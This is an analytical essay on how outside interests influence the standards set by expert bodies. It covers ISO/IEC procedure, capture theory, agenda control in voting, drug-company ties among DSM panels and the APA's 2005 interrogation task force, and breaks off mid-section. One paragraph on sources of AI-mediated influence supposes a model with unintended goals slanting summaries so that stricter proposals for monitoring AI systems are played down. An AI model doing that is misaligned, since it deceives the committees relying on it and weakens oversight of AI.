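# Protecting expert and professional bodies from AI-mediated influence on their standards

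## How expert bodies set standards and how outsiders come to steer them

Expert bodies are professional associations, guideline panels and standards organisations whose authority rests on what their members know. The standards they issue include clinical guidelines, diagnostic manuals, ethics codes and technical specifications. Most are formally voluntary, but judges, insurers, licensing boards, regulators and manufacturers rely on them, often because they lack the expertise to check the reasoning. That reliance gives outsiders a reason to influence the standards, and critics have accused drug companies, government departments and technology firms of doing so.

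Much of the work behind a standard is clerical. The staff or officers who run a committee's meetings, papers, minutes and correspondence are called its secretariat. They circulate drafts and sort comments but do not formally decide anything. Committees now hand some of this work to large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise and answer questions. AI-mediated influence is a change in a standard caused by an AI system's handling of the committee's agenda, evidence, text, records or messages. How new this problem is depends on how committees work and how people steered them before they had AI.

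### What gives a standard its force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards for much of the world, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts that definition and contrasts it with a broader one that covers any rule an expert body sets for the quality of a practice, procedure or product. The broader definition suits medicine and psychology better, since a treatment guideline or an ethics code serves the same purpose as a technical specification.

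A standard usually gains force when another body's rule refers to it. In medicine, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a volunteer panel of clinicians and researchers, gives letter grades to screening tests and other preventive care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private insurers to cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient, so raising a service from C to B shifts its cost from patients to insurers across the country. In psychology, California law directs the state's licensing board to apply the ethics code of the American Psychological Association, a private membership organisation, when it disciplines psychologists.

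In engineering, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to accompany the European Union's AI Act. These will carry a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming that a company following the standard also complies with the law. Roberts and Ziosi note that many of the drafts derive from ISO and IEC texts, so a phrase chosen by an international committee can end up defining legal compliance in 27 countries. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions, and large buyers can add commercial pressure by requiring certification from their suppliers. Even so, the 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported that few companies had so far adopted the international standards on AI.

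### From the question to the published text

ISO and IEC work on standards in stages, which the compliance site Certifico lists as preliminary, proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval, publication and maintenance. Medical and psychological bodies follow much the same sequence under other names.

The first step in setting a standard is choosing the question. The secretariat collects proposals, checks their form and places them on an agenda, and it may have a say in timing. Under ISO/IEC rules in force since 5 October 2026, a committee chair can cut the ballot on a new proposal from twelve weeks to eight after consulting the committee manager, who belongs to the secretariat (Hamaoka, 2026, in a briefing on the changes). Losing four weeks matters to a small national body that still has to find an expert and agree on a position. An AI tool can now scan the literature, rank possible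 topics and word the question. The wording affects which evidence is relevant, because a guideline question that compares a new drug with a placebo requires different trials from one that compares it with an older, cheaper drug.

The body then picks its members. The secretariat invites nominations, collects declarations of interest and often prepares the shortlist. The declarations are meant to reveal conflicts of interest, which are secondary interests, often financial, that create a risk of biased professional judgement whether or not any bias occurs. An AI tool can search publications and payment registers for suitable candidates and undeclared interests. It can also rank candidates, but ranking them by number of publications is likely to favour people from well-funded fields.

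Gathering evidence is the most laborious step in writing medical guidelines. Staff or a contracted review team search databases, discard irrelevant studies and copy results into tables. Language models can do each of these jobs, and some guideline panels already use them. Panel members mostly discuss the tables rather than the papers, so if a reviewer or a tool wrongly discards a study, they are unlikely to notice unless the team publishes its list of exclusions.

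A small group often does the drafting, and the secretariat supplies a template and merges the pieces. An AI model can turn notes into a complete draft in minutes. In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so the choice between them may cost a manufacturer a great deal of money.

The secretariat next publishes the draft, collects comments and sorts them into a table, often with a proposed answer beside each one. Comment resolution is the recorded decision to accept or reject each comment, or to change the draft in response. AI tools can write comments, group thousands of them, summarise each group and draft the replies. Grouping can hide a precise objection. If a tool files one engineer's report of a specific fault with fifty general complaints about cost, the committee may answer the complaints and believe it has dealt with the fault.

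Most expert bodies decide by consensus, which requires seeking general agreement and resolving objections, not only winning a majority of votes. At ISO, a draft goes out for a wider ballot once the technical committee has reached consensus. It needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote, and then the same approval again as a final draft, according to an ISO bulletin (2026). The secretariat counts the votes. In less formal committees, it also helps the chair judge whether consensus exists, and an AI model can supply that judgement by summarising everyone's position.

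In the last stage, the secretariat writes the minutes, makes final edits and issues the text. AI tools can transcribe the meeting, draft the minutes and do the editing. Ordinary minutes show who attended and what the committee decided, but not normally where a sentence came from. A provenance record would show this by logging which person or tool produced each piece of text, from what material and with what instructions.

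The secretariat also has a role when an ISO or IEC standard comes up for review. JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards authorities, quote the rule that a subgroup or the secretariat normally prepares the recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. Members can overrule that recommendation. They can also appeal to ISO's technical management board, which under the ISO/IEC rules hears appeals on decisions about new proposals and every later draft. But an appeal only helps members who notice that something went wrong, and a missing study or misfiled comment is hard to notice.

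### Capture, and what it takes to show it

Political economists have studied for half a century how outside interests come to control the bodies that make rules. In the best-known account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In his view, any industry or occupation with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out, and may also seek subsidies, price-fixing or help against rival products.

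The article's worked example is the weight limits that every US state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Stigler predicted looser limits in states where farms had many trucks, rail hauls were long and roads were good. Across 48 states, those three variables accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence than the regression. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving a single railway station but 7,000 pounds on trucks serving two or more, and it is hard to think of a reason for that rule other than protecting the railways.

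Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers applied the phrase to it. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture happens but object to how scholars have tried to prove it. Stigler argued for deducing a rule's purpose from its effects, but nearly every rule benefits someone, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Their favourite cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railways' view. Generations of writers have cited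 the letter as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by an interested party.

Under their own, narrower definition, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards an industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Other organised interests, such as trade unions, can also capture regulation. An interest may want a rule made stricter, weakened or left unenforced.

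Suppose that a guideline panel recommends an expensive drug, and that half its members have taken fees from the manufacturer. That establishes a conflict of interest. To diagnose capture on Carpenter and Moss's test, an investigator would have to do three further things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence could in principle refute, for instance what a panel concerned only with patients would have recommended, and why;
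- show that the recommendation moved away from that and towards what the company wanted;
- show that the company meant to bring the shift about, and acted on it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high bar will miss some real cases. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still benefits from having the rule, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. The two call for different remedies. A society whose guideline leans somewhat towards a sponsor needs better procedures, and abolishing the guideline would leave patients worse off.

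The test was designed for government agencies and fits expert bodies a little awkwardly. Companies sit openly on technical committees because they will have to build the product, so their presence alone proves nothing. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) favour private standards as a way of governing AI but count susceptibility to industry capture among the drawbacks. They also observe that each organisation's rules on participation, agendas and voting can significantly influence what its standards contain.

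Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how the volume of submissions can decide the outcome of a rulemaking. US agencies have to consider everything that participants send them, and the law doesn't limit how much that is. Well-funded participants send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions for reconsideration throughout the life of a rule. Poorer groups run out of time or expertise and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side. A participant can therefore prevail by wearing the others down, without persuading anybody. Wagner calls the underlying fault "filter failure", meaning that the law gives participants no reason to condense their material before submitting it.

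Information capture of this kind can occur even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anything. Wagner differs here from Carpenter and Moss, who would not call an unintended result capture. For a committee trying to protect itself, the label matters less than the mechanism. Language models affect that mechanism by making long technical submissions easier to write, for poor groups as well as rich ones, and easier to read. A committee that uses AI to summarize a flood of comments is filtering them, but Wagner wanted a filter that would make the senders do the condensing. With an AI summary, much depends on who chose the tool and what instructions they gave it.

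The other mechanism works through regulators' sympathies. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators tend to favour the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. The supporting evidence comes largely from psychology and economics experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though platoons had been assigned at random. In another, experimenters gave some players "star" status, supposedly based on a trivia quiz but effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Kwak adds an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new US consumer-protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied,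 "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

The same could happen to a medical panel whose members trained with, publish with and dine with a company's scientists. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture determined an outcome, because people always have other reasons for their beliefs. The public interest is also often in dispute. For example, a US bank regulator helped banks by classing credit-card late fees as interest, which freed them from most states' limits on those fees, but one could also argue that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. Despite these difficulties, Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture to the same test as any other.

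### Winning by choosing the order of votes

Controlling the agenda requires neither money nor friendship, and its effect can be calculated exactly. For example, a committee might have three equal blocs choosing between options X, Y and Z. Bloc A ranks them X, Y, Z; bloc B ranks them Y, Z, X; and bloc C ranks them Z, X, Y.

When the committee votes on the options in pairs, X beats Y because blocs A and C prefer it, Y beats Z because A and B prefer it, and Z beats X because B and C prefer it. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so no option can be called the choice of the committee as a whole. Suppose the secretariat decides which pair is voted on first, and the winner then faces the remaining option.

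| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y against Z | Winner against X | X | Z |
| Z against X | Winner against Y | Y | X |
| X against Y | Winner against Z | Z | Y |

If members vote honestly, whoever sets the order of votes can get a favoured option adopted by holding it back until the rival most likely to beat it has lost. Suppose a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If Y faces Z first, Y eliminates Z, and X then beats Y. Each vote is fair and each result has majority support.

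The last column shows what happens when members know the whole order in advance and look ahead. In the top row, bloc B likes Y best but can see that Y would then lose to X, its least preferred option. It therefore votes for Z in the first round, and Z goes on to win. Planning ahead changes which order produces which winner, but each option still wins under one of the three orders, so an agenda-setter who foresees the planning can still secure any of them by choosing the order.

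McKelvey showed that the example is not unusual in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and extended the result to a much wider range of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). Suppose options differ along two or more dimensions, such as how strict a limit is and how many products it covers. Unless one option is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

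The practical power of an agenda-setter is smaller than this suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) notes that the full result requires the setter to know everyone's preferences, members to vote honestly, and the setter to be free to add options and put them in any order. Many parliamentary procedures bring in the status quo last, so the setter can only obtain something that a majority prefers to it. Moving a committee far from the centre of its members' opinions also tends to take impractically many votes. An option that beats every rival in a straight contest, known as a Condorcet winner, prevails under any procedure if certain conditions hold, and *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) describes those conditions as arising rather naturally in politics. However, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* found that the setter's influence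 grows again, even over members who plan ahead, when the analysis covers all the kinds of agenda that real committees use.

Some empirical evidence comes from Charles Plott and Michael Levine, who had a chance to shape the agenda when their large flying club chose a fleet of aircraft. The club had to decide by majority vote at a single meeting, with a few hundred options remaining. Their research on the problem, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), concluded that control of the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision in some range of circumstances, though they could not say how wide that range is.

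Expert bodies seldom choose between pairs of options by simple majority. If replacing the text on the table takes three-quarters of the votes, none of the three options can displace another, since each majority in the example is only two-thirds. Whichever option got into the draft first stays there, which gives the advantage to whoever wrote the draft. AI can write that draft. It also weakens one of the protections that Feld and colleagues identified, an agenda-setter's ignorance of what members want, because a model given years of a committee's minutes and comments can at least guess how each member will vote.

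### Four sources of AI-mediated influence

When an AI tool has shifted a standard, there are four possible causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A participant may deliberately use AI to steer a standard. A company might generate hundreds of technical comments, or a committee officer might instruct a model to write up a discussion so that one option looks settled. AI reduces the labour involved, but the intent and action still belong to a person or an organisation, so Carpenter and Moss's test applies without adjustment.

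A firm that sells or trains the model a committee uses could also steer the standard. It could set the model to favour its own products or policies, and the committee might never know. A supplier with a stake in the standard has an ordinary conflict of interest even if it never influences the model's answers.

A model may also favour longer submissions, those in fluent English, or the opinion most common in its training data, without anyone intending it to. Because the result is unintended, it does not meet the test for capture, however large the effect. It resembles Wagner's inadvertent information capture. Unlike one member's bias, it tilts many committees in the same direction if they all use the same model.

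Finally, training can leave a model with goals its developers did not choose, and the model might slant a summary or draft to serve them. For example, a model sorting comments on a standard for monitoring AI systems might play down the stricter proposals. To the committee, this would look the same as an unintended tendency or a supplier's hidden instruction. To tell these causes apart, the committee would need the exact instructions and source material behind the text, repeated runs under varied conditions, and probably access to the model itself, which few medical societies or standards committees can demand.

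## Drug-company payments and the manual of mental disorders

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, defines each psychiatric diagnosis by its symptoms and their severity and duration. The American Psychiatric Association, a doctors' organisation separate from the American Psychological Association, publishes it. Drug companies may have something to gain from the manual even though it recommends no treatments.

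The manual's diagnoses affect everything from insurance claims to court cases, and its links with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases extend its influence abroad, according to *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012). Its categories also matter a great deal when regulators approve psychiatric drugs and when companies extend their patent protection, according to SPS's *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, a commentary published on a British health-service website. If a panel loosens the criteria for a disorder, companies with a drug for it gain potential customers, even though the evidence on the drug has not changed. Critics were suspicious of two proposals for DSM-5, the 2013 edition, for this reason. One would have added a syndrome for people thought to be at risk of psychosis,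 and the other would have widened a disorder related to bereavement.

Work groups do most of the drafting. For DSM-5, 13 work groups with 141 members revised the existing categories and considered new ones, under a task force of 29. In 2008 the American Psychiatric Association said it had chosen the task force from people recommended by clinicians, researchers and other health groups, and that its Assembly and then its Board of Trustees would have to approve the finished manual. But a body voting on a manual covering all of psychiatry is poorly placed to re-examine each criterion, so the criteria depend heavily on who sits in the work groups.

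### Counting the ties

The association required no financial disclosure from the people who wrote DSM-IV, the 1994 edition. In 2006 the psychology professor Lisa Cosgrove and three colleagues, including Sheldon Krimsky, reconstructed the writers' financial ties from published sources such as disclosures in medical journals. They found that 57 per cent of the task force had ties to drug companies.

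For DSM-5, the association began requiring members to declare their industry income from the past three years. From 2007 they could take no more than $10,000 a year from industry and hold no more than $50,000 of its shares. Unrestricted research grants, which gave the researcher full control of the study, did not count towards the income limit. Some psychiatrists had wanted to exclude anyone who had ever taken industry support, but the association noted that industry paid for almost two-thirds of medical research in the United States.

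Cosgrove and Krimsky then went through the disclosures and found that 69 per cent of the DSM-5 task force had ties to drug companies. So did most members of three-quarters of the work groups. Those with ties included 67 per cent of the 12 people in the mood disorders group, 83 per cent of the 12 in the psychotic disorders group and all seven in the sleep disorders group. As with DSM-IV, ties were most common in the groups for conditions that doctors usually treat first with drugs.

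The association also let members report income from speakers' bureaus as "honoraria" on their disclosure forms. Through these bureaus, drug companies hire doctors to give talks about their products, usually with a contractual right to control what the doctors present. None of the 141 members mentioned a speakers' bureau, but Cosgrove and Krimsky searched journals, conference programmes and media interviews and found that 15 per cent had disclosed elsewhere that they belonged to a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

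The association's president, John Oldham, disputed this account in Psychiatric News' *Article Misrepresents Industry Ties of DSM Workers*, replying that 72 per cent of the 153 people then working on the manual had reported no relationship with the drug industry in the previous year. Both figures can be right, because Cosgrove and Krimsky's headline percentage covered the task force and the three years before each member's nomination, whereas Oldham's covered everyone working on the manual and only the latest year, after the limits had taken effect.

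Oldham's objection to the comparison with DSM-IV is stronger. The 2006 study probably missed ties that nobody had been obliged to disclose, which would make its figure too low. The association's research director, Darrel Regier, complained that it had also counted ties from years after DSM-IV was published, which would make its figure too high. The apparent rise from 57 to 69 per cent is therefore weak evidence that ties had become more common. The figures are better evidence that ties remained common after the association began requiring disclosure.

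For DSM-5-TR, a revision of the manual's text published in 2022, the association did not post members' disclosures. By then, however, researchers could look up payments in Open Payments, a public government database. US law requires drug and device manufacturers to report their payments to physicians and teaching hospitals or risk large fines, as *Industry payments to physician journal editors* explains, and the government has collected these reports for the database since August 2013. For *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), Davis, Diianni and colleagues checked the manual's 168 contributors against Open Payments. The database could cover only the 92 who were US-based physicians. Of those, 55 had received a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019.

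| Edition | People counted | Evidence of ties | Share with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-IV | Task force | Published sources, such as journal disclosures | 57% |
| DSM-5 | 29 task force members | Members' own forms, covering three years before nomination | 69% |
| DSM-5-TR | 92 US physicians on the panels and task force | Companies' reports to Open Payments, 2016–19 | 60% |

The 60 per cent is close to the share of US physicians in general who take industry payments. *Ask a Doctor a Question*, a 2025 review, cites a finding that 57 per cent took some payment between 2013 and 2022, with a median of only $48. Nine in ten of the paid DSM-5-TR contributors had received food or drink, worth about $89,500 in total according to BioSpace's *DSM-5 Panel Members Received $14.2M in Industry Funding*. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who studies such payments, suspected that many of the 55 had taken only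 a free meal.

The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding* reported that the 12 people working on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million, about 60 per cent of the total, including $2.7 million that went to one person. About 70 per cent of all the money was for research, which the association's limits had largely exempted. Cosgrove and Krimsky had objected to that exemption in 2012, arguing that a large grant may also make the recipient feel obliged to the company. Excluding research money, the 55 contributors received about $4.2 million over four years, an average of roughly $76,000 each. This included nearly $1.2 million for consulting and $1.8 million for speaking and similar services.

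### From ties to bias

The association replied that the people who made the final decisions had little or no industry income. It had capped that income at $5,000, and the data support this for the task force. Only two of the task force's six US physicians appear in Open Payments, with four-year totals of $196 and $793, according to BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric 'bible' received over $14m from industry*. In *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding*, the association also told MDedge that a standing committee had read every contributor's disclosure form, that text by people with relevant interests had gone through extra review, and that the association had deleted any content that showed possible bias.

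The use of reviewers shows that someone was watching, but it gives less protection against influence on the drafting, and the drafters received nearly all the payments. Reviewers can delete a sentence that promotes a product. They would find it harder to spot a criterion slightly broader than a disinterested panel would have written.

Two people who worked on the manuals defended them. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on medication-induced movement disorders, told The Transmitter that it would have been hard or impossible to find enough experts without industry ties, and that he did not think payments had affected the content. William Narrow, a former research director for DSM-5, said he had seen no decision made for industry's benefit. Their testimony counts against deliberate steering, but Cosgrove, who also worked on the 2024 study, suspected implicit bias instead, which people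 may not notice in themselves or their colleagues. She also conceded that the effect on the text remains unclear, because the association had not published transcripts of the panels' meetings or an account of their reasoning.

The DSM studies establish conflicts of interest but do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since no one has shown that the manual's text moved towards what a company wanted or that a company tried to move it. The concentration of ties in panels on conditions treated with drugs does not show either of these things, because companies naturally hire experts on the illnesses their drugs treat.

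Evidence from other committees helps a little. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled studies that compared documents written by people with and without conflicts of interest. They had four usable studies of clinical guidelines, covering 86 in total. Guidelines written by people with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device in question, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69. The data are therefore compatible with conflicted panels being anything from 7 per cent less likely to 69 per cent more likely to make a favourable recommendation.

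Votes by individuals give a more precise result. Across 17,816 votes on committees advising on the approval of drugs and devices, members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote in favour, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.21. A difference of that size could decide a close vote but would seldom change a lopsided one. Nejstgaard and colleagues also analysed guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews together and again got 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44, but they decided on that analysis only after seeing the data.

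Fifteen of the 21 underlying studies did not adequately account for other differences between the documents, such as different drugs or patients. If a drug works well, its maker may have more money to spend on experts and a panel will have better reason to recommend it, so ties and favourable recommendations would go together even if nobody were biased. On the other hand, 11 studies relied entirely on conflicts that authors disclosed, so they probably counted some authors with ties as independent, which would make any real effect look smaller. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the evidence as low to very low certainty, and *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a 2023 guide, likewise concludes that the extent of the influence remains uncertain.

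*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* examined panels that defined common conditions. It found that three companies selling drugs for high blood pressure each had ties to eight of the 11 people who created the category of "pre-hypertension". On the DSM-5 mood panel, Pfizer and Lilly each had ties to five of the 12 members. These figures show that companies had ties to the people defining diseases, but not that the ties affected the definitions.

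Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, the same review in another form, nevertheless advises doctors and patients to prefer guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. This is a sensible precaution if enough unconflicted experts exist. Schatzberg doubted there were enough for his chapter, while Cosgrove told MDedge that every medical discipline has hundreds.

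### Rules for people with interests

The usual standard for guideline panels is *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, published in 2011 by the US Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine). According to Cosgrove's summary, it recommends that the whole panel be free of industry ties or, failing that, that the chair and a majority of members be. For the DSM, she and her co-authors propose a "rebuttable presumption" against conflicts, under which the association would exclude people with industry ties unless no independent expert was available. Even then, they could advise a panel but not take part in its decisions.

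Organisations do not always follow such rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared guideline bodies' stated procedures with the disclosures in their guidelines. Of 41 bodies that said most panel members had to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members declared ties to companies.

The fourth principle of the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline producers, requires panels to disclose interests publicly, where guideline users can easily find them. Critics can then hold panels to this requirement. In 2025, the allergy paper *The ARIA® guidelines and the EUFOREA non-evidence-based algorithm cannot be compared* accused a rival group of listing no conflicts for its treatment algorithm. The principles still leave panels plenty of discretion. A 2026 European guideline, *Diagnosis and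 Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, followed them by telling members about a colleague's relevant interests before that colleague spoke. Its managers saw no need to bar anyone from a vote, but they did stop members from assessing the quality of their own studies, a stage that ordinary voting rules don't cover.

Self-declaration depends on honesty and memory. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) cites a review in which 45 per cent of 14,764 guideline authors had at least one conflict. In the ten studies that looked for undisclosed payments, 32 per cent of authors had them. Payment registers let outsiders do this checking. *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* used one such register, Open Payments, to examine a US group that writes cancer guidelines and limits what its panellists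 may accept. The largest annual total for one panellist, counting only the kinds of payment the limit covers, was $561,856, in 2016. The average fell from $9,253 in 2017 to $5,433 in 2020, though part of the drop may be due to the pandemic, which cut travel and conferences.

Disclosure may also make the person disclosing behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, perhaps because they felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Listeners may not discount the advice enough to make up for this. The 2012 editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* raised the same concern about the association's reliance on disclosure. It appeared in *PLoS Medicine*, which had also published Cosgrove and Krimsky's study.

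It is uncertain how far the experiment applies to expert panels, whose other members know the subject and can argue back. Disclosure also informs people outside the association, who could not have counted the ties without the forms for DSM-5 and the companies' reports for DSM-5-TR. A declaration can therefore be useful to them even if it does not reduce bias in the meeting, but only if the association publishes it.

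### The next manual

In January 2026 the association published its plans for the next edition. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* introduces five papers by a strategic committee the association set up in 2024. The papers propose changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific" and adding patients' circumstances, functioning and quality of life to the assessment. They also propose a process for including biological evidence, such as brain scans, blood markers of inflammation and data from wearable devices. On the association's podcast, *Mental Health Pathfinders*, the committee's vice chair Nitin Gogtay described a "living" digital manual, updated as the science changes instead of every ten or twelve years.

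Both ideas would put new pressure on the conflict-of-interest rules. If a blood test or a wearable device became part of a diagnosis, its manufacturer would have a direct stake in the manual's text, and frequent updates would create more chances to influence it. The roadmap announcement covers the manual's content but not conflicts of interest.

The latest published rules, in the American Psychiatric Association's *Disclosure of Affiliations and Interests Policy* (2023), are stricter for the people in charge than the DSM-5 rules were. Members of the task force and steering committee, and their spouses, may take no more than $5,000 a year from industry for direct services, and most members of these groups must have no interest in industry. The board can make exceptions for compelling reasons, and research support is still exempt.

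The rules are looser than before for the people who do most of the writing. Work group members, text reviewers and section editors must disclose their interests but face no limit on income, whereas DSM-5 panel members had a $10,000 cap. Dollar amounts stay confidential. The policy predates the strategic committee and does not list it in any tier.

The policy also requires recusal, or withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict. A chair or other senior member with a relevant conflict may summarise a position and answer questions, but must then leave both the discussion and the vote. An ordinary member with such a conflict can keep arguing but cannot vote. The distinction is based on the influence senior members can have over a group, though a respected expert who holds no senior position can often have it too.

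All these safeguards assume that an interest belongs to a named person who can declare it, give it up or leave the room. That assumption sometimes fails even for people. Cosgrove, writing for the American Association of University Professors, pointed out that the DSM-5 rules did not cover industry money pooled and given to whole university departments, and let members resume their ties as soon as their panel work ended. A profession can also have an interest that no single member would think to declare. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of this, in which guideline panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and the result could be due to chance.

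The association's policy applies to members, outside experts, authors and employees. Open Payments records what companies pay doctors and hospitals. If a panel used a language model to summarise trials or draft criteria, requirements to declare income or give up a vote would not cover the model, because it has neither, and its supplier would not have to fill in a disclosure form.

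## The American Psychological Association and military interrogations

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover a committee's members, but the staff who serve it can also affect its decisions. In 2015, investigators concluded that staff had done so at the American Psychological Association in 2005, when a task force wrote ethics guidelines for psychologists who assist with interrogations. They said the association's ethics director had helped pick the task force's members, written its chair's messages and drafted its report, while coordinating privately with Defense Department officials. Several of the people they named dispute the findings, and three are still suing for defamation.

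### A task force on interrogation

After the attacks of September 2001, the US president authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", such as waterboarding and sleep deprivation, on prisoners who would not talk. The Secretary of Defense authorised similar techniques for the military, but not waterboarding. Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that causing physical pain was torture only if the pain was as severe as that of a serious injury such as organ failure. In November 2004 the New York Times reported a leaked Red Cross allegation that psychologists at the Guantanamo Bay prison had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture".

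In February 2005, the American Psychological Association's board authorised a task force to examine whether the association's ethics code adequately covered national security work and whether it needed a new policy. The *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (American Psychological Association, 2005) opens with these instructions. The task force's conclusions mattered to military psychologists because a licensing board that enforces the code could discipline them for work the association called unethical.

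The group met from 24 to 26 June 2005 and concluded that psychologists could ethically assist with interrogations. Its 12 guidelines barred psychologists from any part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and directed them to try to keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The guidelines did not define these terms, although the government's narrow definition of torture was already public. Less than a week later, the board adopted the guidelines as policy.

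Critics soon accused the association of working with the government. In November 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen renewed the accusations, the board commissioned an inquiry from David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* that association officials had "colluded" with Defense Department officials to produce guidelines that restricted interrogators no more than the department's own rules did. They thought the association's officials mainly wanted to win favour with the department, but also wanted good publicity and more work for the profession. The department employed many psychologists and funded others through grants and contracts worth many millions of dollars.

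### Choosing members and observers

In January 2005 the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and colleagues on the science staff recommended ten people for the task force, four of them military or Defense Department psychologists. The board set the list aside and asked for nominations, which produced 111 names, about 70 per cent from outside the military and government.

A committee of Behnke and three elected officers chose the task force's members. The officers were the president, Ronald Levant; the president-elect, Gerald Koocher; and a board member, Barry Anton. The day before they met, Behnke received a letter from Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the committee chose six people with Defense Department ties, five of whom the letter had named. The committee had no other outside document, and the investigators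 found no sign that the association had consulted any other group in this way. One of the six, a senior army psychologist named Morgan Banks, had commented on the wording of the proposal to create the task force before the board voted on it.

The task force had ten members. Its chair, Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter, had no vote, and six of the nine voting members had Defense Department ties. Anyone who read the list of members could see this imbalance, but they could not see the letter.

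The chair also approved two observers for the task force. In June, a message in the chair's name invited suggestions on the task force's email list. Twenty minutes later Anton proposed Russ Newman, who ran the association's powerful practice directorate, and ten minutes after that Banks agreed. The chair soon confirmed Newman, who was Dunivin's husband. Hoffman and colleagues called this a classic conflict of interest, and said several senior officials knew of it but neither disclosed nor resolved it. The chair also quickly accepted Mel Gravitz, a psychologist and longtime CIA contractor. When Jean Maria Arrigo, one of the three members without defence ties, suggested inviting the American Medical Association's ethicist, nobody pursued the idea.

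Newman and Gravitz sat at the table with the members and joined the discussion. Newman told the investigators that he had spoken up to strongly influence the outcome. An observer who can take part in this way has much of a member's influence without going through the selection process.

### Who wrote the words

Behnke and Moorehead-Slaughter both acknowledged to the investigators that he wrote nearly all the messages she posted to the email list as chair. One of these messages recommended the "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" formula, which Banks had already proposed on the list and had taken from a draft military policy he wrote with Dunivin. Minutes before Behnke sent Moorehead-Slaughter the text of that message, Banks had finished editing a document that made some of the same arguments, and the investigators thought he had probably shared it with Behnke. To the other members, it would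 have looked as though an independent chair was agreeing with one member's proposal.

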